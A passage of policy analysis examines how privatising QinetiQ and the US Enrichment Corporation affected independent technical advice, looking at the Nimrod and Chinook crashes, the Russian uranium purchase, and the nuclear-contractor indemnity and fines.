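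### Advising the buyer and selling to it

Those rules were necessary because QinetiQ could now earn money from both sides of a purchase. The ministry might ask it which bid for a new system was best while another QinetiQ team was working for one of the bidders. Even an honest adviser might favour a colleague's design, and an official without much technical knowledge would have trouble spotting the bias.

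The ministry responded with the Compliance Regime. QinetiQ had to report every potential conflict from a contract it advised or bid on, and propose a "firewall" for the ministry to approve. A firewall usually meant separate teams with separate computers and files. A committee of QinetiQ's board supervised the arrangements, and a ministry official attended as an observer. If a firewall could not solve the problem, and QinetiQ was the ministry's only source of independent advice, the ministry could force the company to withdraw its bid.

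These were serious powers, but the regime still depended on QinetiQ to report its own conflicts of interest and on the ministry to understand them. The firewall also controlled only information, and the people on both sides of it worked for the same company, which had offered shares to all of them since 2003.

During QinetiQ's early years the ministry reduced the risk further by barring the company from defence manufacturing. That restriction ended in April 2008. The Public Accounts Committee warned in *Risks to the Ministry of Defence* that conflicts of interest could then become more numerous and more serious. Kincaid had asked whether the ministry would have to pay consultancy firms for independent advice "at vast expense" if the firewalls did not convince people.

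In June 2008 the committee accepted that the sale had kept the business viable, but it could not yet tell whether the ministry was getting lower prices or better service. No other company could take over the testing contract, whose price the two sides renegotiate every five years. The National Audit Office advised the ministry to compare QinetiQ's costs with those of foreign test ranges and with the company's own past performance. That would help, but a monopoly supplier's past costs may already include years of inefficiency. QinetiQ also depended on the ministry, which accounted for 57% of the company's revenue in 2006 and had awarded most of that work without competition, according to National Audit Office figures quoted by The Register (2007).

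Auditors had found no sign that the conflict rules were failing. In September 2006, the month the Nimrod crashed, the ministry decided to have its own auditors check the rules. No firewall could have prevented the adviser's failure in the Nimrod case.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. The one that crashed, XV230, had entered service in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it had just refuelled in the air when a fire broke out. Most likely, fuel overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment beside a tank and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air.

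Investigators had to leave the crash site early because enemy fighters were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. They worked from photographs and recovered recordings, and accident investigators in Britain and the United States confirmed their main conclusions. The evidence for a fuel fire at the duct is strong. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, and that may be strictly true.

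The risk of fire had built up over twenty years through three changes to the aircraft, each made under different ownership. Hawker Siddeley, a private company, installed the first part of the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended it in about 1979, when the state owned the company, and added the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, after the company was privatised.

From September 2002 the ministry's rules required a safety case for every type of military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case was a chance to find hazards that designers had missed decades earlier. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, wrote the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team completed the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005.

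The defence secretary later asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine what had gone wrong. His report, the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that careful work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. Its executive summary, reproduced in full in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

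BAE Systems had rushed the job and cut corners. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". It had not properly assessed hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, and had left it both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards remained.

QinetiQ never made clear what its role was. It sent someone to the crucial handover meeting without an adequate briefing, and that person asked no searching questions. The company then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Review called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". Haddon-Cave also said QinetiQ should have been the ministry's independent "conscience", according to The Independent.

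The ministry's project team had given the job to a fairly junior person and supervised them poorly. The team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully or properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the work. Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage and had "outsourced its thinking". When it dealt with the remaining hazards itself, it classed the duct fire as "tolerable".

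BAE Systems had already identified and numbered the hazard that probably destroyed XV230. A duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished. People in all three organisations assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flying was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), a lecture to the nuclear industry, compares writing a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on the attitude of the person doing it.

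### How much the sale contributed

Only one of the three organisations the Review blamed, QinetiQ, had come out of the DERA sale. Other evidence is needed to judge whether QinetiQ would have been more careful if it had still been a government agency.

The dates are awkward for anyone who puts the failure down to private shareholders:

| Date | Who owned QinetiQ | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | The ministry, entirely | Safety case begins that year |
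| February 2003 | The ministry 62.5%; Carlyle, managers and staff 37.5% | Safety case under way |
| 2004 | The same | BAE Systems hands over its work; duct ruptures on another aircraft |
| 2005 | The same | Ministry's team completes the safety case |
| February 2006 | Mostly private shareholders after the flotation | In service, with the duct hazard classed as tolerable |
| September 2006 | Mostly private shareholders | XV230 crashes |

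When QinetiQ took part in the 2004 handover, the ministry still owned most of its shares, but QinetiQ's managers were preparing for the flotation and stood to gain a great deal from growth and profit. Carefully reading another company's hazard reports would have added little to either. An adviser that depends on one customer may also avoid asking it awkward questions, but DERA had depended on the ministry even more heavily than QinetiQ did.

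The Review's summary describes carelessness and confusion about who was meant to check what. It does not say that QinetiQ favoured BAE Systems or had something of its own to sell for the Nimrod. Privatisation may have added to the confusion. When the adviser belonged to the ministry, officials could use its staff informally. Once it was a separate company, somebody had to write down its duties and check that it carried them out, and nobody did. Similarly, no one was clearly responsible for the whole site at Pirbright.

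BAE Systems' conduct fits the model by Hart and colleagues, in which a private company cuts costs in ways that reduce quality that a contract cannot specify. A contract can require a list of hazards, but it is much harder to specify how thoroughly someone must think about each one. The customer can discover poor work only by reading it. But BAE had been private since the 1980s, so the DERA sale did not create its incentives.

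Profit can't explain what happened inside the ministry, where the officers and civil servants who approved the safety case had other targets. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, traces the ministry's problems to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The ministry merged the logistics organisations of the army, navy and air force in 2000, and the new organisation's chief told it to cut costs by 20% by 2005–06. When the programme fell behind, the consultants McKinsey calculated that each day's delay cost £1.7 million and recommended reducing staff by 20% to 40%.

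As Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, people concentrated on savings because they were easier to count than safety, even though nobody was earning a fee. A former senior air force officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead, whereas earlier officers had needed to be on top of airworthiness (whether aircraft were safe to fly).

At the same time, the ministry removed many of the people who might have caught the mistake. It abolished the post of chief engineer of the air force and ended full airworthiness audits. It also gave about 100 project teams wide freedom to manage their own equipment, with fewer senior officers above them. The leader of the Nimrod team told Haddon-Cave of feeling "abandoned" when one layer of these officers was removed.

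In July 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned the ministry of low staffing, declining experience, and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials at a meeting that September dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The aircraft then had to fly for longer than planned because its replacement was late. The Review concluded that without that delay, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006.

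Every project team went through the cuts, so the cuts alone can't explain why the Nimrod team failed. The Review partly answers this objection. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the Review, reports that a significant proportion of the military's safety cases had extensive shortcomings. If so, the Nimrod team was typical of a system that rewarded completed documents. Haddon-Cave still criticised individuals in all three organisations. He accepted that the cuts and reorganisation partly explained the failures of two officers on the ministry's Nimrod team, but did not accept them as an excuse.

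Some critics think the decline began earlier. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a self-published account, says that the ministry cut its airworthiness budget by 28% three times in a row from 1991, and argues that the savings after 1998 did little harm by comparison. The account is one-sided and its figures need better support, but its dates match an internal air force review of August 1992, which found that the Chinook helicopter had unreliable systems and inadequate manuals. The ministry was therefore struggling to maintain old aircraft years before the sale.

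The cuts and the ministry's inattention probably explain more of the failure than the sale does. The ministry's own team had the reports, and would have seen the open hazards if it had read them. But the sale took thousands of experts out of the ministry. It also turned one check on the manufacturer into a service that officials had to specify, buy and supervise, at a time when the ministry was cutting the staff who could do that. The Review lists the growing use of industry for work that people in uniform used to do as one of three changes that weakened airworthiness.

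### Doubts about the Chinook

A case from before the sale shows how a state-owned adviser behaved under similar pressure. In the early 1990s the ministry sent its Chinook helicopters to Boeing to be upgraded to the Mark 2, which used software to control the flow of fuel to the engines. Experts at Boscombe Down, a government test centre in Wiltshire, had to decide whether to recommend the Mark 2 for service.

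*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that the centre could not verify the software and considered its behaviour unpredictable. The centre described the risk as "unquantifiable" and recommended extra checks before each flight and a weight limit, so that the helicopter could still land safely on one engine. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) published internal documents from 1993 in which two of the centre's senior staff condemned the software even more strongly.

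The ministry released the helicopter for service on 9 November 1993 without the test centre's support, but it made the centre's recommended restrictions compulsory. People often say that officials overrode their test pilots, which is only half right. The officials had the experts' warning when they decided, whereas QinetiQ gave the Nimrod team no such warning.

The test centre also stood by its doubts about the Chinook Mark 2 when they were unwelcome. Shortly before 2 June 1994 it stopped flying the aircraft because it did not understand the cause of the faults, according to a passage of the 2011 review quoted by the Chinook Justice Campaign. The air force kept flying it within the existing restrictions, as the rules allowed. On 2 June a Mark 2 crashed into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board, including 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and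 intelligence services. Days later a senior air force officer complained in a draft memo that the test centre's attitude "does nothing to engender aircrew confidence in the aircraft", according to Campaign4Change, a journalist's blog.

None of this shows that the software caused the crash. The helicopter carried no flight recorder, and fire destroyed much of the evidence. The investigator found no sign of a fault that could have contributed, except possibly one in an altimeter, but could not confirm that the aircraft had been working properly. The ministry said that the 2011 review did not support suggestions of technical failure, according to Defence IQ's *MoD publishes independent review of Chinook accident*. The review itself was more cautious, agreeing with the original inquiry that the evidence did not establish any cause and noting that a lack of evidence for a fault did not prove there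 had been none.

Public ownership did not ensure that ministers learned the facts either. The original inquiry had not found the pilots negligent, but two senior officers who reviewed its report found them grossly negligent. When officials first briefed the defence secretary, they did not mention this disagreement, or that the air force's own rules allowed such a finding only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The ministry defended the finding for sixteen years, until the 2011 review recommended setting it aside.

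The Chinook and Nimrod cases are only partly comparable. At Boscombe Down, which QinetiQ now runs, experts carried out their own trials of the Chinook and could see the software misbehave, whereas QinetiQ's job on the Nimrod was to check another company's paperwork. A state-owned adviser might have done that badly too. Still, the Chinook testers gave the ministry a clear warning that embarrassed the air force, and they had no shares or future contracts to consider.

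### Where the ministry gets its advice now

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to do more of its own thinking. The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). In April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that belongs to the ministry but is independent of the people who buy and fly aircraft. The ministry also took responsibility for compiling its own aircraft safety cases, with the manufacturer providing the initial design evidence. While an aircraft is in service, a senior officer now holds its safety case, and the new regulator audits that safety case.

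The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, published *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for people who write safety cases. Its chapter on common mistakes draws on the Nimrod. QinetiQ announced in *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ* that it had appointed a retired High Court judge to oversee an investigation of its own advisory work.

Rebuilding the ministry's expertise has been harder. Haddon-Cave had recommended that the ministry identify the skills it needed to be an intelligent customer. After checking progress in 2012, the MAA External Audit Panel reported in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* that finding and keeping enough qualified people would "remain a challenge". The new regulator had never been fully staffed. The panel did not establish whether the officials who bought equipment now knew enough to deal with industry as equals.

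The ministry therefore gets advice from several sources. Dstl's scientists work inside government, while the ministry has fewer nuclear specialists than it once did, and some are on loan from AWE. QinetiQ's 25-year contract to run the test ranges was due to last until 2028. The ministry planned to award more research contracts by competition to depend less on QinetiQ, but the National Audit Office doubted in 2007 that there were enough other suppliers.

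The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025* (2025) describes another reorganisation, the ministry's biggest in more than fifty years, which includes a new National Armaments Director and targets for signing contracts much faster. Officials have good reasons to want new technology sooner. But the time it takes to sign a contract is as easy to measure as a 20% saving, and faster contracts will leave less time to read what the supplier has sent.

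## A nuclear enterprise with private shareholders: the United States Enrichment Corporation

The United States sold all of the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) on the stock market almost five years before Britain sold its first shares in QinetiQ. USEC ran the country's only two plants for enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the lighter form that splits easily, and enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for power stations or above 90% for weapons. The plants forced uranium gas through a long series of filters, which the lighter form passes slightly more easily. This process used enormous amounts of electricity.

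USEC's shareholders bought the company for good, unlike the consortium at AWE, which held its shares under a contract that the ministry could end. But the state kept the two plants and leased them to USEC. The company also bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads on the government's behalf, and every shipment replaced fuel that it could have made itself.

### From state plants to the stock market

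The Atomic Energy Commission built the plants at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky, in the 1950s to supply the weapons programme. From the 1960s the plants turned to fuel for power stations. In 1992 Congress moved the enrichment business from the Energy Department to USEC, a wholly government-owned corporation that was to act commercially and prepare for sale.

Under a second law, passed in 1996, the sale had to provide for the company's long-term viability, keep both plants operating and protect a reliable domestic supply of uranium, according to the U.S. Code's *Sale of Corporation*. The government could seek the highest price only as far as those aims allowed.

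On 28 July 1998 the government sold its entire interest, 100 million shares, according to USEC's *Prospectus* (1998). GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) puts the proceeds at nearly $1.9 billion, including about $1.4 billion from the shares and $500 million that USEC borrowed and handed over. The Treasury also kept $1.2 billion from the corporation's accounts. The government relied on the 1996 law and on agreements with the company, and did not keep a golden share like the one Britain later held in QinetiQ.

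### Buying Russia's warheads

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from Russia over 20 years, for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute it into reactor fuel before shipping it. The purchase would keep the material from thieves and hostile states and give Russia a reason to keep dismantling warheads. *Energy from Bombs*, an article on the origins of the deal, explains that the 1992 proposal assigned the buying to the enrichment business, which was then part of the Energy Department. The business kept that job when Congress turned it into a corporation and after the Treasury sold the corporation.

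The price of enriched uranium has two parts, one for the natural uranium and one for the work of enriching it. The trade measures the work in separative work units, called "units" here. Richard Miller, an analyst for the union at the two plants, gave Congress these figures in the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000):

| One unit of enrichment, early 2000 | Dollars |
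|---|---|
| Making one more unit at USEC's own plants, outside the summer | about 60 |
| Selling a unit under a new contract | 80–85 |
| Buying a unit from Russia, including shipping | about 88 |
| Average cost of a unit from USEC's own plants | over 95 |
| Average price across USEC's sales that year | about 110 |

On a new contract at $83 a unit, USEC earned $23 on an extra unit that it made itself and lost $5 on a Russian one. It bought about 5.5 million Russian units a year, so the $28 difference came to $154 million a year. USEC's own estimate of the yearly cost to its shareholders was lower, about $100 million, perhaps because its electricity cost far more in summer.

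The average cost of over $95 exaggerates any saving from buying Russian fuel, because it includes wages and upkeep that USEC had to pay however little the plants produced. Russian fuel also raised that average. By Miller's count, it displaced 47% of USEC's production, which spread the same fixed costs over fewer units, and the average rose from $78.50 in 1995 to $97 in 2000.

Miller's union had opposed the sale, but official figures support its account of the Russian price. The payments to Russia that GAO lists work out to about $87 a unit for the first ten months of 2000, and GAO found that market prices were roughly 10% below what USEC paid. GAO also found that USEC was still making money on the Russian fuel, because most of its customers had signed contracts years earlier at higher prices. This was a problem for shareholders because those contracts would run out.

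### Warnings before the sale

Joseph Stiglitz, an economist who served on the President's Council of Economic Advisers from 1993 to 1997, opposed the sale from inside the administration. He told the committee that most decisions he had faced there were hard to judge, but that this one had large risks and almost no gain. He said a private USEC would do what it could to slow the Russian shipments, and he doubted that any regulator could stop it.

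The Council had evidence from USEC's time as a state corporation, when Russia offered to sell much more uranium and USEC refused, then made a payment that Stiglitz called "hush money" to keep the matter secret. USEC's representatives later assured officials at a White House meeting that they would never slow the shipments, unaware that some of those present already knew of the agreement. Stiglitz wrote in *Former CEA Chairman Joseph Stiglitz*, an essay for the Council's seventieth anniversary, that the discovery halted the sale of USEC only temporarily.

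The episode also weakens his case a little, because USEC refused the uranium while the state owned every share. An order to act commercially and prepare for a sale was enough to create the conflict. But a minister can dismiss a state corporation's managers and change its orders, which was no longer possible after the sale.

Others raised alarms in the final weeks before the sale. Senator Pete Domenici, who had supported privatisation, learned that USEC would enter the market with 30 million pounds more government uranium than Congress had assumed in 1996. He feared that selling it would lower the price and give Russia less reason to continue its uranium deal with the United States. William Burton, a USEC board member, asked for a briefing from Domenici and national security officials. According to transcripts that the union obtained through a court order, Burton was told that inviting them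 might "inflame the market". The board approved the share sale by three votes to one, with one abstention.

The board had also heard doubts about AVLIS, the laser enrichment method on which the company's future depended. USEC needed a new method because its old plants could not compete for long with European centrifuges, which spin the gas and use far less electricity. The Energy Department had already spent more than $1.7 billion on AVLIS. Two groups of companies that wanted to buy USEC told the board that they would limit or delay spending on it.

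The bidders had an interest in a lower price, so their doubts needed an independent check, but the board's chairman asked the chief executive, William Timbers, to reply to them. Timbers favoured a share offering, which would leave the existing managers in charge. By Miller's account, the board's financial advisers stood to earn $7.5 million if the sale went through. As at Britain's defence research agency, the people best placed to judge the plan stood to gain from it. USEC abandoned AVLIS in June 1999, less than a year after the sale.

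### Russia stops shipping

The first problem was the natural uranium. Under the original contract, USEC paid Russia for it after using or reselling it. The 1996 law instead required USEC to return an equal quantity, which Russia had to sell itself under American quotas and European trade restrictions. Meanwhile, USEC was selling some of the 73 million pounds of uranium that the Energy Department had given it before privatization. Its annual income from natural uranium rose from $25.9 million in 1997 to $101.6 million in 2000, while the uranium price fell.

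Russia was unable or unwilling to sell at those prices and halted shipments of reactor fuel in late 1998. By then Congress had set aside $325 million to buy the uranium left over from 1997 and 1998, and shipments resumed in 1999. USEC's sales were only part of the cause, since other cheap uranium was available and Russia had halted deliveries for much of 1997, when the government still owned USEC. But as a private company with uranium stocks to sell and dividends to pay, USEC had no reason to hold its uranium back to help Russia.

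In the autumn of 1999 USEC considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million. It argued that falling prices had cut the profit it had expected when it became private. The energy secretary replied that the company's true need "may be much lower, or zero". USEC received no money and decided in December to stay, reasoning that leaving would cost it more.

The government had trouble judging the claim. A presidential order had given an oversight committee "access to all information" about the Russian deal, but an Energy Department official told GAO that the department had to rely on USEC for figures on USEC's costs. USEC said it had supplied everything officials asked for. The committee kept no minutes and had never prepared the procedure for replacing USEC that the President had ordered in 1998. Officials interviewed other companies but could not show GAO any analysis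 of them.

### A promise with exceptions

Before the sale, USEC agreed with the Treasury to keep both plants open until 2005, with some exceptions. One applied if the company's credit rating fell below investment grade, the level at which lenders consider a borrower fairly safe. The union warned in 1998 that the exceptions were loopholes.

In February 2000 USEC said it would buy back 20 million of its own shares, although its profits were falling. Standard & Poor's downgraded its debt the next day. An analyst at Morgan Stanley, the bank that had led the share offering, wrote that buybacks could cause such a downgrade and so let USEC close a plant, which would save $100 million a year. Miller accused the company of engineering the downgrade to escape its duty to keep the plant open. The timing lends the accusation some support, but USEC's earnings were collapsing anyway, and the Treasury did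 not investigate. In Hart and colleagues' terms the contract was incomplete, and the company controlled one of the conditions that ended its duty.

USEC announced in June 2000 that it would stop enriching uranium at Portsmouth a year later. The Energy Department then committed $630 million, partly to keep the plant ready to restart for five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reviewed USEC's finances, because the law barred it from certifying the company if doing so would harm the domestic supply. It took no action after concluding that refusing a certificate would do the same harm, which meant it could hardly threaten to close the only domestic supplier.

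### The case for the sale

Supporters could point first to the proceeds, which fell between the $1.6 billion the Clinton administration had expected and GAO's best-case estimate of $3.5 billion, both reported by Government Executive (1997). But part of what investors paid was for uranium that the government could have sold itself. At the prices of those years, about $9 to $15 a pound, the 73 million pounds were worth roughly $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion.

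The government also sold at a good moment. It sold the shares at $14.25, and by October 2000 they had lost more than 60% of their value. Timbers told Congress that world demand for enrichment had fallen by 18% since the sale and market prices by 15%. If the state had kept the company, taxpayers would have borne that loss and would still have owned two plants that were nearly fifty years old. Timbers argued that the enterprise had been failing under the Energy Department. Stiglitz accepted that efficiency had improved, but credited the improvement to the years when USEC was a state corporation.

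The government had also managed the plants poorly. Congressional hearings in 1999 and 2000 dealt with workers who had unknowingly handled contaminated material, mostly decades before USEC existed. The government remained liable for that contamination after the sale. But the laws that created USEC made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an outside inspector of the plants, and the commission's representative testified that USEC ran them safely.

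The best evidence in favor of selling USEC is that its purchase of Russian uranium worked. Officials at the National Security Council, the State Department and the Energy Department told GAO that USEC had paid on time and done its job satisfactorily. By October 2000 Russia had diluted about 103 tonnes. The last shipment arrived in December 2013, within the agreed 20 years, and brought the total to the planned 500 tonnes, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads.

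Thomas Neff, the physicist who conceived the purchase, still thought the arrangement was wrong. In the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, he argued that USEC's actions had often conflicted with its public aims. *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* argued that both USEC and the government wanted a stable supply of the fuel.

Each description fits different years. By late 2000 USEC had tentatively agreed with Russia on a below-market price, and once Portsmouth closed it had less capacity of its own to protect. The conflict eased at the expense of Russia, which stood to earn less than expected, and of workers in Ohio.

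### Bankruptcy and Centrus

USEC now needed to replace its last old plant and chose centrifuges based on an Energy Department design, but it struggled to pay for them. In 2012 and 2013 the Energy Department transferred uranium to the company in deals that gave it operating cash, according to World Nuclear News' *DoE uranium transfers in question* (2014). The government cared because USEC was the only company enriching uranium with American technology, which international agreements require for the uranium used in American weapons, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014). GAO questioned whether the transfers were legal.

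Paducah stopped enriching uranium in May 2013, and the plant went back to the Energy Department. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. Its lenders took most of the new shares, and the old shareholders kept about 5%. Investors had lost nearly everything, as the owners of a failed company should. The 1998 sale had transferred the financial risk to them, but the government still needed what the company did.

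Centrus is still privately owned, with shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and the Energy Department again backs it. Under a contract that began in 2019, it built a small set of centrifuges at Piketon, the site of the old Portsmouth plant. Since 2023 they have produced fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%, which many new reactor designs need. In June 2026 the department chose Centrus for a $900 million order to expand the plant, with options worth up to $170 million more, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026).

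Centrus is also raising money from private investors. In September 2026 it priced a $500 million share offering (Centrus Energy, *Centrus Announces Pricing of $500 Million Underwritten Public Offering*, 2026). In the third quarter it earned $31.6 million on revenue of $55.5 million (Centrus Energy, *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results*, 2026). The first new centrifuge left its factory in Tennessee in October, and Centrus expects the first of the new capacity in 2029, sixteen years after Paducah closed.

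## Who pays and who is punished after an accident

When the US government sold USEC, its uranium enrichment company, it kept the liability for contamination from earlier decades at the company's two plants. It gives much broader protection to the contractors that run its nuclear laboratories. If their work releases radioactive material and harms the neighbours, the Energy Department pays the damages, whoever was at fault. Congress later added fines so that careless contractors would still lose money. Public bodies are hard to punish because taxpayers pay their fines.

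### The Price-Anderson promise

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage nuclear power. Weapons contractors and power companies each received up to $500 million of government indemnity. The power companies also had to buy as much private insurance as they could, which came to $60 million, according to a U.S. Senate report. The two arrangements now differ much more.

The Energy Department must now indemnify every contractor whose work could cause a nuclear accident. The cover extends to subcontractors, suppliers and even parties with no connection to the work, such as an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor, the example used in the Senate's 1957 hearings. It applies even when the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act* (2023), a report to Congress.

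A neighbour harmed by a release sues in the local federal court, which mostly applies that state's ordinary law on injury and property. If the accident did substantial damage outside the site, the contractor gives up its usual defences, so the neighbour does not have to prove carelessness. The department then pays, up to a limit for each accident. If the damage exceeds the limit, the President has to send Congress a plan for compensating everyone else. The department's indemnity does not cover acts of war, workers' compensation claims, or the equipment involved in the accident.

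Commercial reactors have a similar limit, but the industry pays. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

| | Commercial reactor | Energy Department contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Pays first | Private insurance, $500 million per site | Energy Department |
| Pays next | Owners of all 95 large reactors, about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge | Energy Department |
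| Limit per accident | About $16.3 billion | About $16.6 billion |
| Above the limit | Congress decides | Congress decides |

No American reactor accident has yet used up the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the largest claims, about $71 million. But the second layer gives every reactor owner, unlike laboratory contractors, a reason to care how its rivals run their plants.

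The department argues that few companies or universities would run its sites without the indemnity, because one accident could bankrupt them. They could not buy insurance instead. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers the country's commercial reactors, told the department's contractors that it had "routinely declined" to insure them, citing the sites' old contamination and history of lawsuits. In 1998 the pool had estimated that it could offer at most $200 million of cover, for a yearly premium of $500,000 to $2 million. Premiums for 60 main contractors would have cost the department $30 million to $120 million a year, since it reimburses their costs.

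The department says it has paid out less than that since 1998. Its largest payment was $375 million, for the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver. In 2019, a subcontractor working for Los Alamos broke open a sealed radioactive source at the University of Washington, an accident that cost about $150 million and forced more than 200 researchers and staff to move out. Together these come to about $525 million, against at least $700 million in premiums over the same period, which supports the department's claim. However, an insurer would also have charged careless operators more, while the indemnity is free for every contractor.

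The indemnity is clearly better for the neighbours than a claim against a company that cannot pay. The department says the indemnity also makes contractors more careful, because it attracts better companies and comes with safety rules and fines. That depends on whether the fines have any effect.

### A fine or a fee cut, but not both

In 1988 Congress allowed the department to fine indemnified contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules. A separate law on ordinary workplace safety set a maximum fine of $70,000 for each violation, which adjustments for inflation had raised to $121,876 by April 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Enforcement*, a copy of the regulation. Employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break the nuclear safety rules can also face criminal charges.

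The 1988 law exempted seven operators by name from nuclear safety fines, according to the U.S. Code, including the University of California at Los Alamos and Livermore and AT&T at Sandia. *Two leading bidders for Los Alamos Lab contract have checkered safety records* (Moss, 2018) reports that the university was fined several million dollars at Los Alamos between 1996 and 2005, and $1.3 million at Livermore, but that the government largely waived the fines because the university was a non-profit. Congress ended the exemption for contracts signed after August 2005. A non-profit operator can now be fined up to one year's fee for nuclear safety violations.

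The department can also punish a contractor by cutting its fee. For any one breach of the workplace rules, though, it can impose either a fine or a fee cut, "but not both" (FindLaw). Congress presumably wanted to avoid punishing a company twice for the same fault. But the department's enforcement staff propose fines, while other officials decide the fee, and those officials also want the contractor to deliver warheads on time. Once they have cut the fee a little, the enforcement staff can no longer impose a large fine for the same breach.

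A fee cut can be a heavier penalty than a fine. In 2010 the department withheld $3.08 million from Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, which runs a nuclear site in South Carolina, over poor hazard assessments and electrical safety, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DOE Withholds $3 Million from Contractor for Safety Violations* (2010). In August 2025 a worker at the same site lost a thumb. The company lost $203,270 of its fee for that accident and other safety failings, according to the NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026). That was more than the maximum fine for a single one-day violation. But the site still had safety failings fifteen years after the much larger 2010 penalty.

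The NNSA sometimes follows the same principle where the workplace law does not apply. It found five violations of nuclear safety rules in the 2021 incidents at the Los Alamos plutonium building but proposed no fine, because it had already cut Triad's fee. Its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023) calls this "enforcement discretion". Companies without such a fee are easier to fine. After an accident at a construction site at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the Department of Energy proposed that Engert pay $59,000, taking into account the firm's prompt corrections (the department's *DOE Cites Engert, LLC for Worker Safety and Health Violations* (2025)).

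### Counting the fines

In 2017 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, tried to measure how much contractors lost after accidents. Its reporters built one database of yearly profits at ten nuclear sites over ten years and another of the department's enforcement actions there. Few accident reports were public, so the reporters used freedom-of-information requests and, in one case, a lawsuit. They also read contracts and interviewed workers and officials (*How we got this story*, 2017).

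The department waived or significantly reduced 19 of the 21 major fines the enforcement staff had calculated. It gave up $3.3 million of a possible $7.3 million. Over the same decade, the contractors earned an average of 86% of the maximum profit their contracts allowed, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture at nuclear weapons labs* (2017).

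| Site | Profit over ten years | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | $345.7m | 96% |
| Sandia | $257.3m | 96% |
| Idaho | $169.7m | 93% |
| Nevada | $241.4m | 91% |
| Livermore | $299.8m | 85% |
| Y-12 and Pantex | $692.2m | 84% |
| Savannah River | $116.9m | 80% |
| Los Alamos | $558.8m | 78% |

These profits total about $2.7 billion. All 21 fines, collected in full, would have come to about 0.3% of that, so the waivers made little financial difference. By the same figures, the contractors missed out on roughly $430 million of possible profit, about sixty times the proposed fines. Losing part of the fee was therefore the only financial penalty large enough to matter, and most of the fee depended on work other than safety.

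The Center's best evidence that waivers did harm comes from Sandia, which a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran at the time. In August 2011 workers there were melting lithium, a highly flammable metal, when a heater cracked and the liquid sprayed onto a coolant pipe. The explosion lifted the roof and knocked a worker to the floor. Investigators found that the project was far enough behind schedule "to encourage short cuts". The NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2014) cited the company for seven violations. The agency proposed a fine of $412,500 but waived all of it, crediting the company with improving its safety culture.

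By then Sandia had had two more serious accidents, a battery fire in 2012 and a detonator that went off in a worker's hand in 2013. In 2015 the NNSA cited the company for both, and the agency's head wrote that Sandia's earlier corrections "had not been effective". The NNSA imposed no fine because it had already withheld $686,000 of the company's 2014 fee, partly over the detonator. The company still earned $26.3 million for 2014, 93% of the maximum.

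The department has a reasonable argument for reducing fines. Under its enforcement policy, reproduced by FindLaw, it rewards contractors that report and correct their own failings. The department relies heavily on what contractors tell it, and a contractor that expects the full fine every time has a reason to keep quiet. Some of the 19 reductions may show the policy working as intended. The argument is weaker for the Sandia explosion, because nobody could have hidden it and the promised improvements did not prevent another accident.

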